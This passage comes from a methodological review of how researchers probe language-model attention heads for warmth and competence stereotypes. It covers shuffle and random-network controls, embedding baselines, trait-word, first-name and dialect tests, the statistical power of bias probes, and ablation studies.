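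Shuffling within categories avoids some of these problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success on a task from hidden states at different positions. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which states were labeled as successes.

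All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Their average advantage in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

For stereotypes, the categories could be occupations, races and ideologies. If occupations have higher competence utilities than ideologies on average, a probe can get a fairly high ρ just by detecting that "nurse" is an occupation. Shuffling the utilities among the occupations, and separately among the ideologies, keeps that difference in averages, so a probe must also order the groups within each category to score higher than the control.

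### What the input embeddings already reveal

Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can memorise, but not how well the words alone predict the real labels. To measure that, the researcher fits a probe to the model's input embeddings, before any attention head has processed them.

D'Souza tested for surface cues in GPT-2 Small by giving the classifier each sentence's average embedding instead of its head outputs. The classifier was right 73.4% of the time, as often as the probe on all 144 heads. A classifier that received only the position information was right 52.3% of the time. Accuracy from word embeddings was highest for race, at 78.0%, followed by profession (71.1%), gender (66.3%) and religion (63.4%). The religion figure is the least certain because only 79 of StereoSet's 2,106 fill-in-the-blank items concern religion.

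D'Souza concludes that the model inherits bias from its embeddings. A simpler explanation is that the classifier relied on the meanings of trait words such as "dirty" and "clean". When two sentences differ only in the trait word, a linear classifier can only use that word to tell them apart, because every other word adds the same amount to both averages. A non-linear classifier could take the group into account, but the equal scores are no evidence that the heads added anything beyond the words themselves.

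The two probes might still succeed on different sentences. A researcher could check this by training a probe on the embeddings and head outputs together and seeing whether it does better than a probe on the embeddings alone.

The interpretation changes when the text names a group without describing it. The embedding of "nurse" may already associate the word with warmth, since the model learned it from text in which people describe nurses. According to *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), earlier researchers recovered well-documented group stereotypes from word embeddings using lists of words about warmth and competence. If a head predicts warmth no better than the embedding of the group's name does, the model may have learned the stereotype, but the head may only have copied it from the embedding.

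The comparison is fair only if both probes use the same tokens. In the study of ambition and envy, probes on the embedding layer had close to 50% accuracy, while those on later layers did much better. But the embedding probe used only the last token of each text, which carries little information about ambition, so Abdelwahab and colleagues expected this result. An average over the whole text, like D'Souza's, would have been a stronger baseline.

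### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model whose weights had all been replaced with random numbers. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. The paper notes that correcting for the number of tests would remove these findings. But a probe on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment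 better than chance on held-out sentences, which multiple testing doesn't explain.

The probe could succeed because a random network still distinguishes between words. "Awful" starts from the same random vector each time, and the random layers transform that vector without erasing it. When "awful" appears in both training and test reviews, the probe can learn which label the word predicts.

To separate such effects from what a model has learned, the paper compares the trained network with 100 random versions of the same design. It uses the p-value formula above, with each $T_b$ now coming from a random network instead of a shuffle. The results differed between three tasks:

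| Task and model | What changed in the random versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | All weights | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed reliably from the random networks |
| Part of speech, BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | All layers, but not the embeddings | The final layers beat the random networks |

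The sentiment probes did improve relative to the random networks in later layers, so BERT may have learned something about sentiment, but above-chance accuracy was poor evidence that it had.

The place names are the closest parallel to group names. The probe predicted their latitude and longitude, and was scored by R², the share of the variation it explains. R² was about 0.45 on the raw embeddings and about 0.38 after they had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the names' embeddings, and the trained layers added a little more.

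For stereotype probes, a randomised network is a more informative baseline if it keeps the learned embeddings and only its layers are randomised. If all the weights are random, the starting vector for "nurse" has no connection to the vectors for "teacher" or "banker", so a probe can't use it to place an unseen group. The correlation on held-out groups should then be near zero, and almost any trained head would beat it. If a trained head also beats networks with learned embeddings and random layers, its score depends on something the layers learned, and not just on a random mixture of the embeddings.

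This test takes little compute even for a large model, because it requires no retraining. SCoUT needs 98 prompts per dimension, so 20 random versions of LLaMA3.3-70B would process 3,920 short prompts across two dimensions. The researcher should record the best head in each random version, because a typical random head would be too weak a baseline.

### Sentiment, frequency and status

None of the controls so far can tell warmth from something the model has genuinely learned that goes along with warmth. General approval is the most obvious candidate. Suppose a head carries only the sum of warmth and competence, with both equally spread across the groups. If the two dimensions are unrelated, the sum correlates with each of them at

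$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

If warmth and competence correlate at 0.3, the figure rises to 0.81. A head could therefore appear to encode both warmth and competence well without encoding either one separately.

Groups with mixed stereotypes can be used to test whether a head's warmth and competence probes merely track approval. In SCoUT, housekeepers are stereotyped as warm but not competent, and CEOs as the reverse. A warmth probe should therefore rank housekeepers above CEOs, and a competence probe should rank them below. If both probes merely track approval, they will rank the two groups in the same order, and one of them will be wrong. Calculating ρ on the mixed groups alone would show whether this happens.

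For other cues, the researcher can ask how much of the correlation remains once we account for the cue. Let $p$ be the probe's predictions, $u$ the utilities and $c$ the cue, for example the frequency of each group's name in ordinary text. The partial correlation is

$$\rho_{pu \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{pu} - \rho_{pc}\,\rho_{uc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{pc}^2)(1-\rho_{uc}^2)}}$$

Suppose the predictions correlate with the utilities at 0.80. If frequency correlates with both at 0.3, the partial correlation controlling for frequency is 0.78, so frequency explains almost none of the result. If frequency correlates with both at 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.28.

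Status will be the hardest cue to separate from competence. Wu and colleagues point out that people often judge a group's competence from its profession or social class, and that texts which mention a group's status often describe its competence too. In the human ratings discussed earlier, status and competence correlated at 0.94, which leaves only about 12% of the variation in competence independent of status, and 98 groups are too few to reveal much about so small a remainder. A better test would add groups whose status and competence should differ, such as skilled manual workers and people who inherited their money.

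*Probing the Probes* shows how well a probe can do on correlated cues alone. For each object, such as a horse, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe to separate images with a horse from images without one. They then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other images without a horse.

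The second probe could detect horses even though its training data contained none. Across the 148 objects, these false-positive probes detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

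Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. The accuracy figures support this, but the cosine similarity between the two probes is less convincing. The first probe selects the second probe's training images, so the second will tend to recover the first one's direction whatever that direction represents. A probe that detected horses by shape would also have false positives, perhaps images of cows, and a second probe trained on them would resemble the first.

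The experiment used an image network and whole layers, so we can't assume that the gap would be as small for attention heads. But a researcher could repeat it with text. The second probe would train on names of things that aren't social groups, such as "kitchen" or "hospital", which the warmth probe had scored as very warm or very cold. If the second probe ranked nurses, bankers and the other groups almost as well as the original, the original's accuracy would not show that it measures beliefs about people.

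### When other heads carry the same information

Even if a head passes all these controls, singling it out may not be justified, because several others might pass them equally well. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large overlap between heads. It used about 30,000 tokens of web text to fit linear models that predict one head's queries, keys or values from those of other heads at the same token. In Llama-3.1 8B, five other heads predicted a head's keys with an average R² of 0.76.

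The heads acquire this overlap during training. In a version of the model with random weights, predicting a head's keys from one other head gave an average R² below 0.05. As another model, OLMo-2, was trained, a head's best predictors were increasingly in its own layer.

Naming one head as the place where a model encodes warmth is risky if its neighbours carry much of the same information, because a slightly different list of groups could rank one of them first. In LLaMA3.3-70B, two heads that share keys and values will have nearly identical outputs if both attend mainly to the group's name.

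However, the study measured queries, keys and values, whereas the stereotype probes use head outputs. An output is a sum of values weighted by attention, so the result for keys doesn't directly apply to outputs. The values overlapped least. In OLMo-2, the matrices that produce different heads' values stayed nearly at right angles throughout training, while those for keys increasingly overlapped. Replacing a head's values with predicted ones also harmed the models' performance more than replacing its keys did.

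The direct test of whether the top head's warmth information is unique is to predict its warmth score, $w \cdot z$, from the outputs of other heads on new groups. Even a high R² for predicting the head's whole output wouldn't answer this question. If warmth accounts for 1% of the variation in that output, other heads could predict 76% of it and miss warmth entirely, or predict very little of it and still capture warmth.

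Research on individual neurons suggests that a list of special components can be useful without being unique. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that a tiny share of a model's feed-forward neurons signals when the model is making up an answer. In Gemma 3 4B, sparse probes, which may use only a few inputs, selected 22 neurons in total across three sets of questions. The probes predicted false answers better than chance, and switching off the selected neurons had a small effect that switching off random neurons in the same layers didn't reproduce.

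But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. The selection also changed when Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both of two lists divided by the number in either, was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. When they used a ridge penalty instead of one that forces most weights to zero, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the top-ranked ones.

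Sparse probes are especially prone to instability, because they tend to pick one of several similar inputs arbitrarily. Fitting a separate probe to each head avoids that problem, but the ranking can still be unstable. SCoUT's top 1% contains about 51 heads. Two random lists of 51 from 5,120 would share about half a head on average. If two resamples of the groups produced lists with 34 heads in common, the Jaccard index would be 34/68 = 0.5. An overlap so far above chance would support the claim that some heads carry more warmth information than others, but a third of each list would still depend on which groups were sampled.

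### An order for the controls

It makes sense to start with the controls that can invalidate all the others. For each one, this is the result we would expect if the heads carry a stereotype:

1. Test the probes on unseen groups, and keep names that share words together. The correlation should remain well above zero.
2. Shuffle the utilities, refit every head and record the best score each time. The real best score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, which should be around 0.38 or lower if all 98 groups get unseen predictions.
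3. Shuffle the utilities within categories such as occupation and race. The real probe should do better, because it also orders the groups inside each category.
4. Account for name length, frequency, sentiment and status, and check the groups with mixed stereotypes separately. Most of the correlation should survive, and the warmth and competence probes should order the mixed groups differently.
5. Fit the same probe to the embeddings of the names. The head should do better if it adds information. If the two tie, the head may have copied a real association.
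6. Keep the embeddings, randomise the layers and record the best head in each version. The trained model's best head should beat nearly all of them.
7. Resample the groups and rank the heads again, then try to predict the top heads' warmth scores from other heads. If the information is specific to the named heads, the list should stay largely the same and the other heads should predict those scores poorly.

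## Testing the probe on human-rated words and unfamiliar cues

The controls so far all use prompts that name a group, but a probe can also be tested on other words. A researcher fits a warmth probe to group names such as "nurses" and "bankers", then applies it without retraining to words that people have rated for warmth, such as "kind" and "cruel". If "kind" scores higher, the probe is detecting something that group names and trait words share, which memorising the groups couldn't explain.

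For SCoUT, the test also brings in human judgment, because people supplied the word ratings, whereas the utilities come from the model.

Out-of-distribution cues are inputs of a different kind from the training data. For a probe trained on group names, they include trait words, first names and dialects.

### Where the ratings come from

Much of this work starts from word lists that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske built in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. They took seed words from the psychological literature and expanded the list using WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. The warmth and competence lists have about 280 seed words and 4,700 added words, according to *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*. Each word is labeled +1 or −1 on one dimension. For example, "trustworthy" is +1 for warmth and "lazy" is −1 for competence.

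These labels don't show degree, and each covers only one of a word's two dimensions. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, addressed both problems by having people rate 235 adjectives from the seed lists on both dimensions, using best-worst scaling. In the usual version, raters see a few words at a time and pick the highest and the lowest. A word's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as highest, minus the share in which they picked it as lowest. If "caring" appears eight times and raters pick it as warmest six times and never as coldest, it scores 0.75.

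SCoUT uses a lexicon whose three authors did all the rating themselves. They agreed closely, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 for warmth and 0.83 to 0.88 for competence. But three colleagues who work on stereotypes together may share assumptions that other people don't, so we can't judge from their agreement how well the scores represent the public's view.

Newer resources are larger or include context. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, describe Words of Warmth, a lexicon Mohammad released in 2025 that now covers more than 42,000 words and phrases. They also built W&C-Sent, a dataset of social media posts that express an opinion about a person or group. Four to seven people rated each post on each dimension.

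| Resource | Size | Ratings | Main drawback for testing probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype content dictionaries | About 5,000 words for warmth and competence | +1 or −1 on one dimension | No degrees |
| Fraser and colleagues | 235 adjectives | −1 to 1 on both dimensions | Only three raters |
| Words of Warmth | Over 42,000 words and phrases | Warmth, its two parts (trust and sociability) and competence | No context |
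| W&C-Sent | 1,633 pairs of a post and its target | −3 to 3 on trust, sociability and competence | 70% of the pairs concern three US politicians |

W&C-Sent is useful because its posts can convey a trait without naming it. In one post, the writer asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". Raters scored the post as portraying religious people as highly incompetent, though it contains no word like "stupid".

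People find such posts harder to rate than single words, especially for competence. Ayesh and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves, whose scores correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Averaging all the raters' scores gives a more reliable result than using either half, with an estimated reliability for competence of 2 × 0.56/1.56 = 0.72. A probe that captured competence perfectly would therefore correlate with the averaged ratings at only about √0.72 = 0.85.

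### SCoUT's test with trait words

Wu and colleagues put each adjective into a neutral sentence, such as "The person is known as kind by others." They record each head's output at the adjective, so in a model like Llama the later words "by others" don't affect it. For each dimension, they take the 20 heads that best predicted the groups' utilities, apply the probes they had fitted to the groups, and average the 20 predictions.

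They then compare the 25 words with the highest human ratings ($W^+$) to the 25 with the lowest ($W^-$). If $\hat{u}_w$ is the average prediction for word $w$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{w \in W^+} \hat{u}_w - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{w \in W^-} \hat{u}_w$$

For comparison, they calculate the same gap between the ten highest and ten lowest groups:

| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
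| Gap between groups | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Gap between words | 0.081 | 0.038 |

All four gaps have the expected sign. Competence separates the groups more than warmth does, but separates the words less. Wu and colleagues conclude that the competence heads are tied more closely to group identity and the warmth heads to word meaning.

Wu and colleagues draw their explanation from social psychology. People often infer a group's competence from its status, and text that mentions a group's status tends to describe its competence too, so a model can learn to link competence with the group's name. Warmth depends more on the situation, such as whether a group is competing or cooperating with others. Since status doesn't reveal this, writers have to describe warmth directly, and the model learns it through words like "friendly". This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. One test would be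 to count how often such words occur near group names in training text.

Warmth and competence use different heads and different probes, so a gap of 0.08 on one may not be equivalent to a gap of 0.08 on the other. Comparing words with groups within each dimension is safer. The word gap is 93% of the group gap for warmth and 30% for competence, which supports the asymmetry between the two dimensions. But if the group gaps come from the same groups that Wu and colleagues used to fit the probes, overfitting has inflated them, and it may have inflated the competence gap more.

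The similar gaps for warmth are also weaker evidence than they look. Wu and colleagues read a word's output at a single token but average a group's output over its prompt, which dilutes the differences between groups. In the earlier example, where 3 of 20 tokens carried information, a head that responded equally strongly to words and groups would give a word gap almost seven times the group gap. A ratio of 0.93 could therefore mean that the head responds much more weakly to words than to groups.

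The paper gives no intervals for the gaps, so we also don't know how precise they are. If the predictions within each set of 25 words have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the gap is 0.05 × √(2/25) = 0.014, and both word gaps are clearly above zero. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error is 0.028. The warmth gap would then be almost three standard errors above zero, but the competence gap would be only 1.3 standard errors above zero, which could easily be chance.

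### Why the predictions differ so little

The utilities of the ten highest and ten lowest groups should differ by roughly 3.5, but the probes' predictions for them differ by only about 0.1.

Imperfect prediction explains some of the difference, since an ordinary linear fit with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the gap to about 0.8² × 3.5 = 2.2. Averaging over 20 heads explains none of it, because the gap between two averages is the average of the 20 gaps. Something else must have made the predictions more than ten times smaller.

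A ridge penalty could do this without harming the rank correlation. Take a head whose output is a single number with a standard deviation of 0.016 across the 98 groups. The sum of squared distances from the mean is $s^2$ = 98 × 0.016² ≈ 0.025. With λ = 1, a common default in software, the penalty multiplies the probe's weight by

$$\frac{0.025}{0.025 + 1} \approx 0.024$$

The penalty shrinks a gap of 3.5 to 0.09, but it multiplies every group's prediction by the same factor (apart from a constant), so their order and ρ stay the same. With 128 numbers, the penalty shrinks some directions more than others and can change the order, but ρ can stay high if the useful directions are among those that vary most. Rescaling the predictions after fitting would also shrink the gap without changing ρ.

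The small gaps are therefore compatible with the high correlations, but we can't read them as amounts of warmth. A word gap of 0.081 doesn't mean that the model represents "kind" people as 0.081 standard deviations warmer than "cruel" ones. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the predictions across all 235 words would make it easier to interpret.

### Comparing extremes is an easy test

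Each comparison uses the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated words in the lexicon, where a weak relationship is easiest to see. Suppose the predictions correlate with the human ratings at only 0.3 across all 235 words, and both are roughly normally distributed. The two groups' ratings differ by about 3.5 standard deviations, so we would expect their predictions to differ by 0.3 × 3.5, or about one standard deviation. That gap would be nearly four times its standard error of about 0.27 standard deviations, even though the probe would explain only 9% of the variation in the ratings.

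An alternative is to report ρ for all 235 words. Fraser and colleagues reported correlations for their own model, which uses a separate language model's sentence representations to place sentences on the warmth and competence dimensions. On words held out of training, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.870 for warmth and 0.858 for competence. A probe trained on groups should do less well, because their model was trained on other trait words. But a correlation of 0.7 would support a very different conclusion about SCoUT's heads than one of 0.3, and the gap can't distinguish between them.

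### Word meaning and general approval

A system can separate warm words from cold ones without any beliefs about social groups. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* used FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The study used the seed words to find directions for warmth and competence, then used those directions to classify 3,159 other words. The best version was right 85.0% of the time for warmth and 85.8% for competence. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because about 70% of the warmth words in the full list are negative, so always guessing "cold" would do fairly well. Still, much of the information needed to separate "kind" from "cruel" is available in the words alone.

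SCoUT's test is harder in one respect because its probes learned from groups. The direction that separates nurses from criminals must also separate "kind" from "cruel". The heads therefore respond to something the names and the words have in common. This could be warmth, but it could also be general approval, since nurses are more popular than criminals and "kind" is more positive than "cruel".

General approval could produce the asymmetry between warmth and competence. Ayesh and colleagues note that earlier work treats valence (how pleasant a word is) as the largest component of warmth. If valence matters less for competence, a head that carries only approval would separate warm words from cold ones better than competent words from incompetent ones.

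Wu and colleagues apply the warmth probe to words chosen for warmth and the competence probe to words chosen for competence. A researcher could also apply the warmth probe to words that differ in competence but have warmth ratings near zero. If "brilliant" and "stupid" both have neutral warmth ratings, but "brilliant" scores well above "stupid" on the warmth probe, the probe is at least partly measuring approval. This test needs no new data, because Fraser and colleagues rated every word on both dimensions.

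The researcher can also compare words that are equally pleasant but differ in warmth. There may be too few such pairs among 235 adjectives, but Words of Warmth is large enough to supply many more. Alternatively, the researcher can calculate how much of the correlation with warmth remains after accounting for valence. Suppose the predictions correlate with warmth at 0.60 and with valence at 0.65, and warmth and valence correlate at 0.85. The partial correlation with warmth is then only 0.12, so nearly all of the apparent success would come from valence.

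Negated sentences test whether the probe responds to more than the adjective. Fraser and colleagues compared sentences such as "These people are always friendly" with versions that replaced "always" with "never". A baseline that averaged fixed word vectors classified 92% of the "always" sentences correctly but only 8% of the "never" sentences, because changing one word barely changed the average. Their chosen model, which represents the sentence as a whole, classified 98% of the "always" sentences and 96% of the "never" sentences correctly.

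A researcher could run the SCoUT probes on "The person is never known as kind." If the prediction for "kind" stays high, the head probably carries the word's meaning rather than the description of the person. Reading the head at the end of the sentence would also help, because the model may not have combined "never" and "kind" by the time it processes "kind."

The wording around the adjective also matters. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) classified dictionary words in 12 language models, placing each word in a sentence written by Llama 3, a dictionary example or a Reddit comment, or giving it no context. Accuracy was fairly stable for Llama-3-8B, but it was much lower for GPT-2 with Reddit comments and markedly lower for BERT with no context. SCoUT uses a single template, so it can't show how much its results depend on the wording.

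Even with all these changes, the word test doesn't test for stereotypes about groups, because a head could pass it while carrying only the meanings of warmth words. For evidence of an association, we need cues that suggest which group someone belongs to without describing their traits.

### First names

Schuster and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They used trait words to define warmth and competence directions, then applied these to 100 first names common among American women and 100 common among American men, each placed in a plain sentence such as "This is Mary".

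Female names scored as warmer in all 12 models, and male names scored as more competent in most of them. The exceptions were GPT-Neo, where female names scored higher on both dimensions, and OLMo, where the difference in competence wasn't statistically significant. General approval can't explain the typical pattern, because it would raise the same names' scores on both dimensions.

This is better evidence of a stereotype than SCoUT's word test, but it doesn't concern attention heads. Schuster and colleagues averaged each model's representations over all its layers. The same 200 names would make a good test of SCoUT's heads. If the warmth probes, which were trained on group names, ranked Mary above James and the competence probes ranked James above Mary, the heads would very probably carry a gender stereotype. The researcher should first check that the two sets of names are similarly common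 and split into similar numbers of tokens.

### Impressions from how people write

People also form impressions of strangers from their writing. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown tested whether language models represent similar impressions of users when they read their messages. They asked each of three models to write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They combined 131 warmth traits with 104 competence traits and also used each trait alone, which gave about 275,000 messages per model. They then fitted probes to predict from a model's activations whether a message's author was supposed to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

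The label describes the imaginary author, and the message usually doesn't state the trait. For example, one message from a "caring, unintelligent" user begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors". To check that people infer the intended traits, four researchers compared pairs of messages. Their choices agreed well with the labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence.

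The probes were more reliable than the models' answers. When a user asked for the model's impression of them, the three models answered "warm" at least 96% of the time, whatever the intended trait, so an auditor who relied on these answers would have missed nearly all of the difference between intended traits. The models did better when asked about the author of a text, with 62 to 81% accuracy for warmth, but the probes reached 80 to 90%.

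Deas and McKeown trained most of these probes on the feed-forward networks, but they also tried the head outputs of each layer. Fitting failed for numerical reasons in some layers. In the others, the probes again outperformed a classifier based only on which words the message contained. Warmth and competence can therefore also be decoded from a layer's heads taken together.

The word-only classifier's results offer some support for SCoUT's asymmetry. The classifier scored nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence, apparently because warm and cold messages differ in word choice, while competent and incompetent ones differ more in style. Single adjectives have no style, so they may be a poor test of a competence probe.

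Deas and McKeown then used the probes to compare tweets in African American Language, a variety of English associated with many Black Americans, with tweets in White Mainstream English. In Llama-3.1 8B, the more a tweet resembled African American Language, the lower the probes scored its author on warmth (a correlation of −0.32) and competence (−0.52).

The two sets of tweets may also differ in topic and tone, so the researchers repeated the test on pairs of texts with the same content in each dialect. Relative to its uncertainty, the difference was very large for competence (t = −24.78) and smaller for warmth (t = −3.89). Five versions of each probe scored every pair. If the researchers counted these five scores as separate observations, the t-statistics could be too large by a factor of up to √5. Dividing by √5 would leave a very strong result for competence, at about −11, but reduce warmth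 to about −1.7.

Even the competence result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned a stereotype that people who speak African American Language are incompetent, or the probe may be responding to informal spelling, which was common in the "incompetent" messages used to train it. Either would disadvantage these users if it affected the model's answers, but only the first would be a stereotype about a group. A researcher could separate them by adding typing errors and internet slang to the mainstream texts. If this lowered their competence scores to the level of the African American Language texts, spelling could account for the result.

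The probes' predictions were also related to how the models answered 2,000 real users. The expected number of hedging words, such as expressions of uncertainty, was 50% to 70% lower, depending on the model, when a probe predicted certain competence than when it predicted certain incompetence. Another language model also rated the answers as better when the probes scored the user as warmer or more competent. These correlations don't show that the models use the information the probes read, because a vague question could both make a user seem less competent and require a more cautious answer.

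### When most texts mention no group

A probe may fail on one of these harder tests because the model has no such association, or because too few of the texts contain a relevant cue. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), Hai and Li worked out how to tell these two causes apart. They fitted probes for gender, race, religion and age to the middle layers of six models, using pairs of sentences that differed only in a group word, such as "man" and "woman".

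When every sentence contained a group word, the probes scored an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and category, meaning they always scored sentences from one group higher than sentences from the other. With the same models, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of 300 sentences contained a group word. The rest had random labels, which left the probes nothing to detect in those sentences.

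Their formula predicts the best AUC that any classifier can reach. Let α be the share of texts with a group word. Let $s$ be the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in standard deviations along the direction that separates them best. Now draw one text at random from each group:

- With probability α², both texts contain a group word, and the full distance $s$ separates them.
- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does. Hai and Li assume that neutral texts lie midway between the groups, so half the distance separates the two texts.
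- With probability (1 − α)², neither does, and the probe can only guess.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a separation of 8 and 30% of texts marked, the first Φ is almost exactly 1 and the second is 0.998. The result is

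$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 0.998 + 0.49 \times 0.5 \approx 0.75$$

The measured scores were a little lower, as we would expect from probes that had to learn from only 300 sentences.

The formula also shows why we can learn so little from a perfect score. When every text is marked, a separation of 4 already gives an AUC above 0.997. Qwen2.5-7B had a separation of about 8 for gender and GPT-2 XL had one of about 40 for age, but both scored 1.000. The probes also only had to detect which group a sentence mentioned, not a stereotype about that group.

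The wording of the templates also inflated the separations, which fell by about half or more when another language model paraphrased the sentences. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but the AUC was still 0.984, so the drop would have been hard to notice from the AUC alone.

To decide whether a failed test means anything, Hai and Li compare the best possible AUC with the score that chance could produce. With $n$ test texts divided equally between two groups, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about

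$$\sigma_0 \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

For 300 texts, the standard error of the AUC is 0.033, so an AUC must exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.555 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If only 5% of the texts contain a cue and the separation is 8, the best possible AUC is 0.549, so even an ideal probe would miss the signal more often than not. Hai and Li would call this test underpowered, and a null result would be no evidence that the model is unbiased. With 2,700 texts, the threshold falls to 0.518 and an ideal probe would almost always detect the signal.

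A null result is informative only if the test had a good chance of finding an effect of the size the researcher cares about, so the researcher has to choose that size and estimate the share of marked texts in advance. Cross-validated scores also vary more by chance than the formula predicts, because the training sets overlap. Hai and Li measured this extra variation and recommend multiplying $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which raises the threshold for 300 texts to 0.577.

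Every prompt in SCoUT contains a group name or a rated adjective, which makes stereotype information as easy to find as possible. If someone ran the warmth probes on 300 ordinary social media posts and found nothing, the attention heads might still carry warmth information, because most posts don't mention a social group.

Hai and Li found that texts without a group word can still contain information about the group, contrary to the formula's assumption. They applied the probe trained to separate "man" from "woman" to sentences that named an occupation but no gender. It scored male-dominated occupations as more male than female-dominated ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This is close to the test needed for SCoUT, since the probe was trained on one kind of cue and tested on another, in sentences that named people without describing them.

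But the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The 160 sentences covered only 16 occupations, nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated. If sentences about the same occupation get similar scores, the effective sample size is closer to 16 than 160, and the AUC of a probe with no predictive power would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The lowest result would then be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance and the highest 2.5. Using 100 occupations would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06.

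## Testing whether the model uses the heads

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head, while steering tests whether shifting activations along some direction is enough to change the output. A head can pass one test and fail the other.

### Causal mediation on gender bias

An early study of this kind, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and the part that doesn't. It ran GPT-2 on two sentences that differed in gender, then copied the behaviour of one component from the second run into the first, rather than removing or pushing heads.

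Suppose the text is "The nurse said that" and the model gives "he" a quarter of the probability it gives "she", a ratio of 0.25. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 5, which is 20 times as high. The researcher then restores "nurse" but makes one head behave as it did for "man". If the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.30, changing that head alone has multiplied it by 1.2. Vig and colleagues subtract 1 from each factor, which gives a total effect of 19 and an indirect effect through the head of 0.2.

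Vig and colleagues tested attention heads using sentences about occupations in which only a pronoun changed. A few heads, concentrated in the middle layers, had much larger indirect effects than the rest. This is better evidence that the model uses the heads than a probe's score, because changing a head changed the output. The copied attention weights also came from a real sentence, so the head was always in a state that ordinary text could produce. But the study copied attention weights, not head outputs, so its result concerns where the heads attend.

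### What ablation can miss

As we saw with leave-one-out scoring, switching off heads one at a time can make each look unimportant when others do the same job. Switching them all off together may not show whether the model uses them either. If the heads carry warmth information at "nurse", switching them off still leaves the name in the text, and a later head could attend to it and supply the information again.

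Ablation can also make a head look important for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Suppose a head outputs (5, 0.2) for nurses and (5, −0.2) for bankers. Only the second entry distinguishes the groups, but setting the whole output to zero also removes the 5, which later layers may use for something else. Replacing the output with its average over all groups, (5, 0), removes only the difference between them. The studies of stereotype heads mostly set outputs to zero, so they need to compare the effect with that of ablating other heads to show how much of it comes from general damage to the model.

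### Switching off heads in BERT

Yang and colleagues switched off the heads that their gradient method had ranked highest for gender bias in BERT, then measured the model's SEAT score again. They also measured pseudo-perplexity, which rises as BERT gets worse at predicting missing words.

| Heads switched off | SEAT score | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three highest-ranked | 1.21 | 4.16 |
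| Three lowest-ranked | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing three of the 144 heads lowered the bias score by 10%, so most of the measured bias remained. Removing three random heads left the score almost unchanged. Removing the other 42 heads with positive scores as well brought no further reduction and did much more damage to the model.

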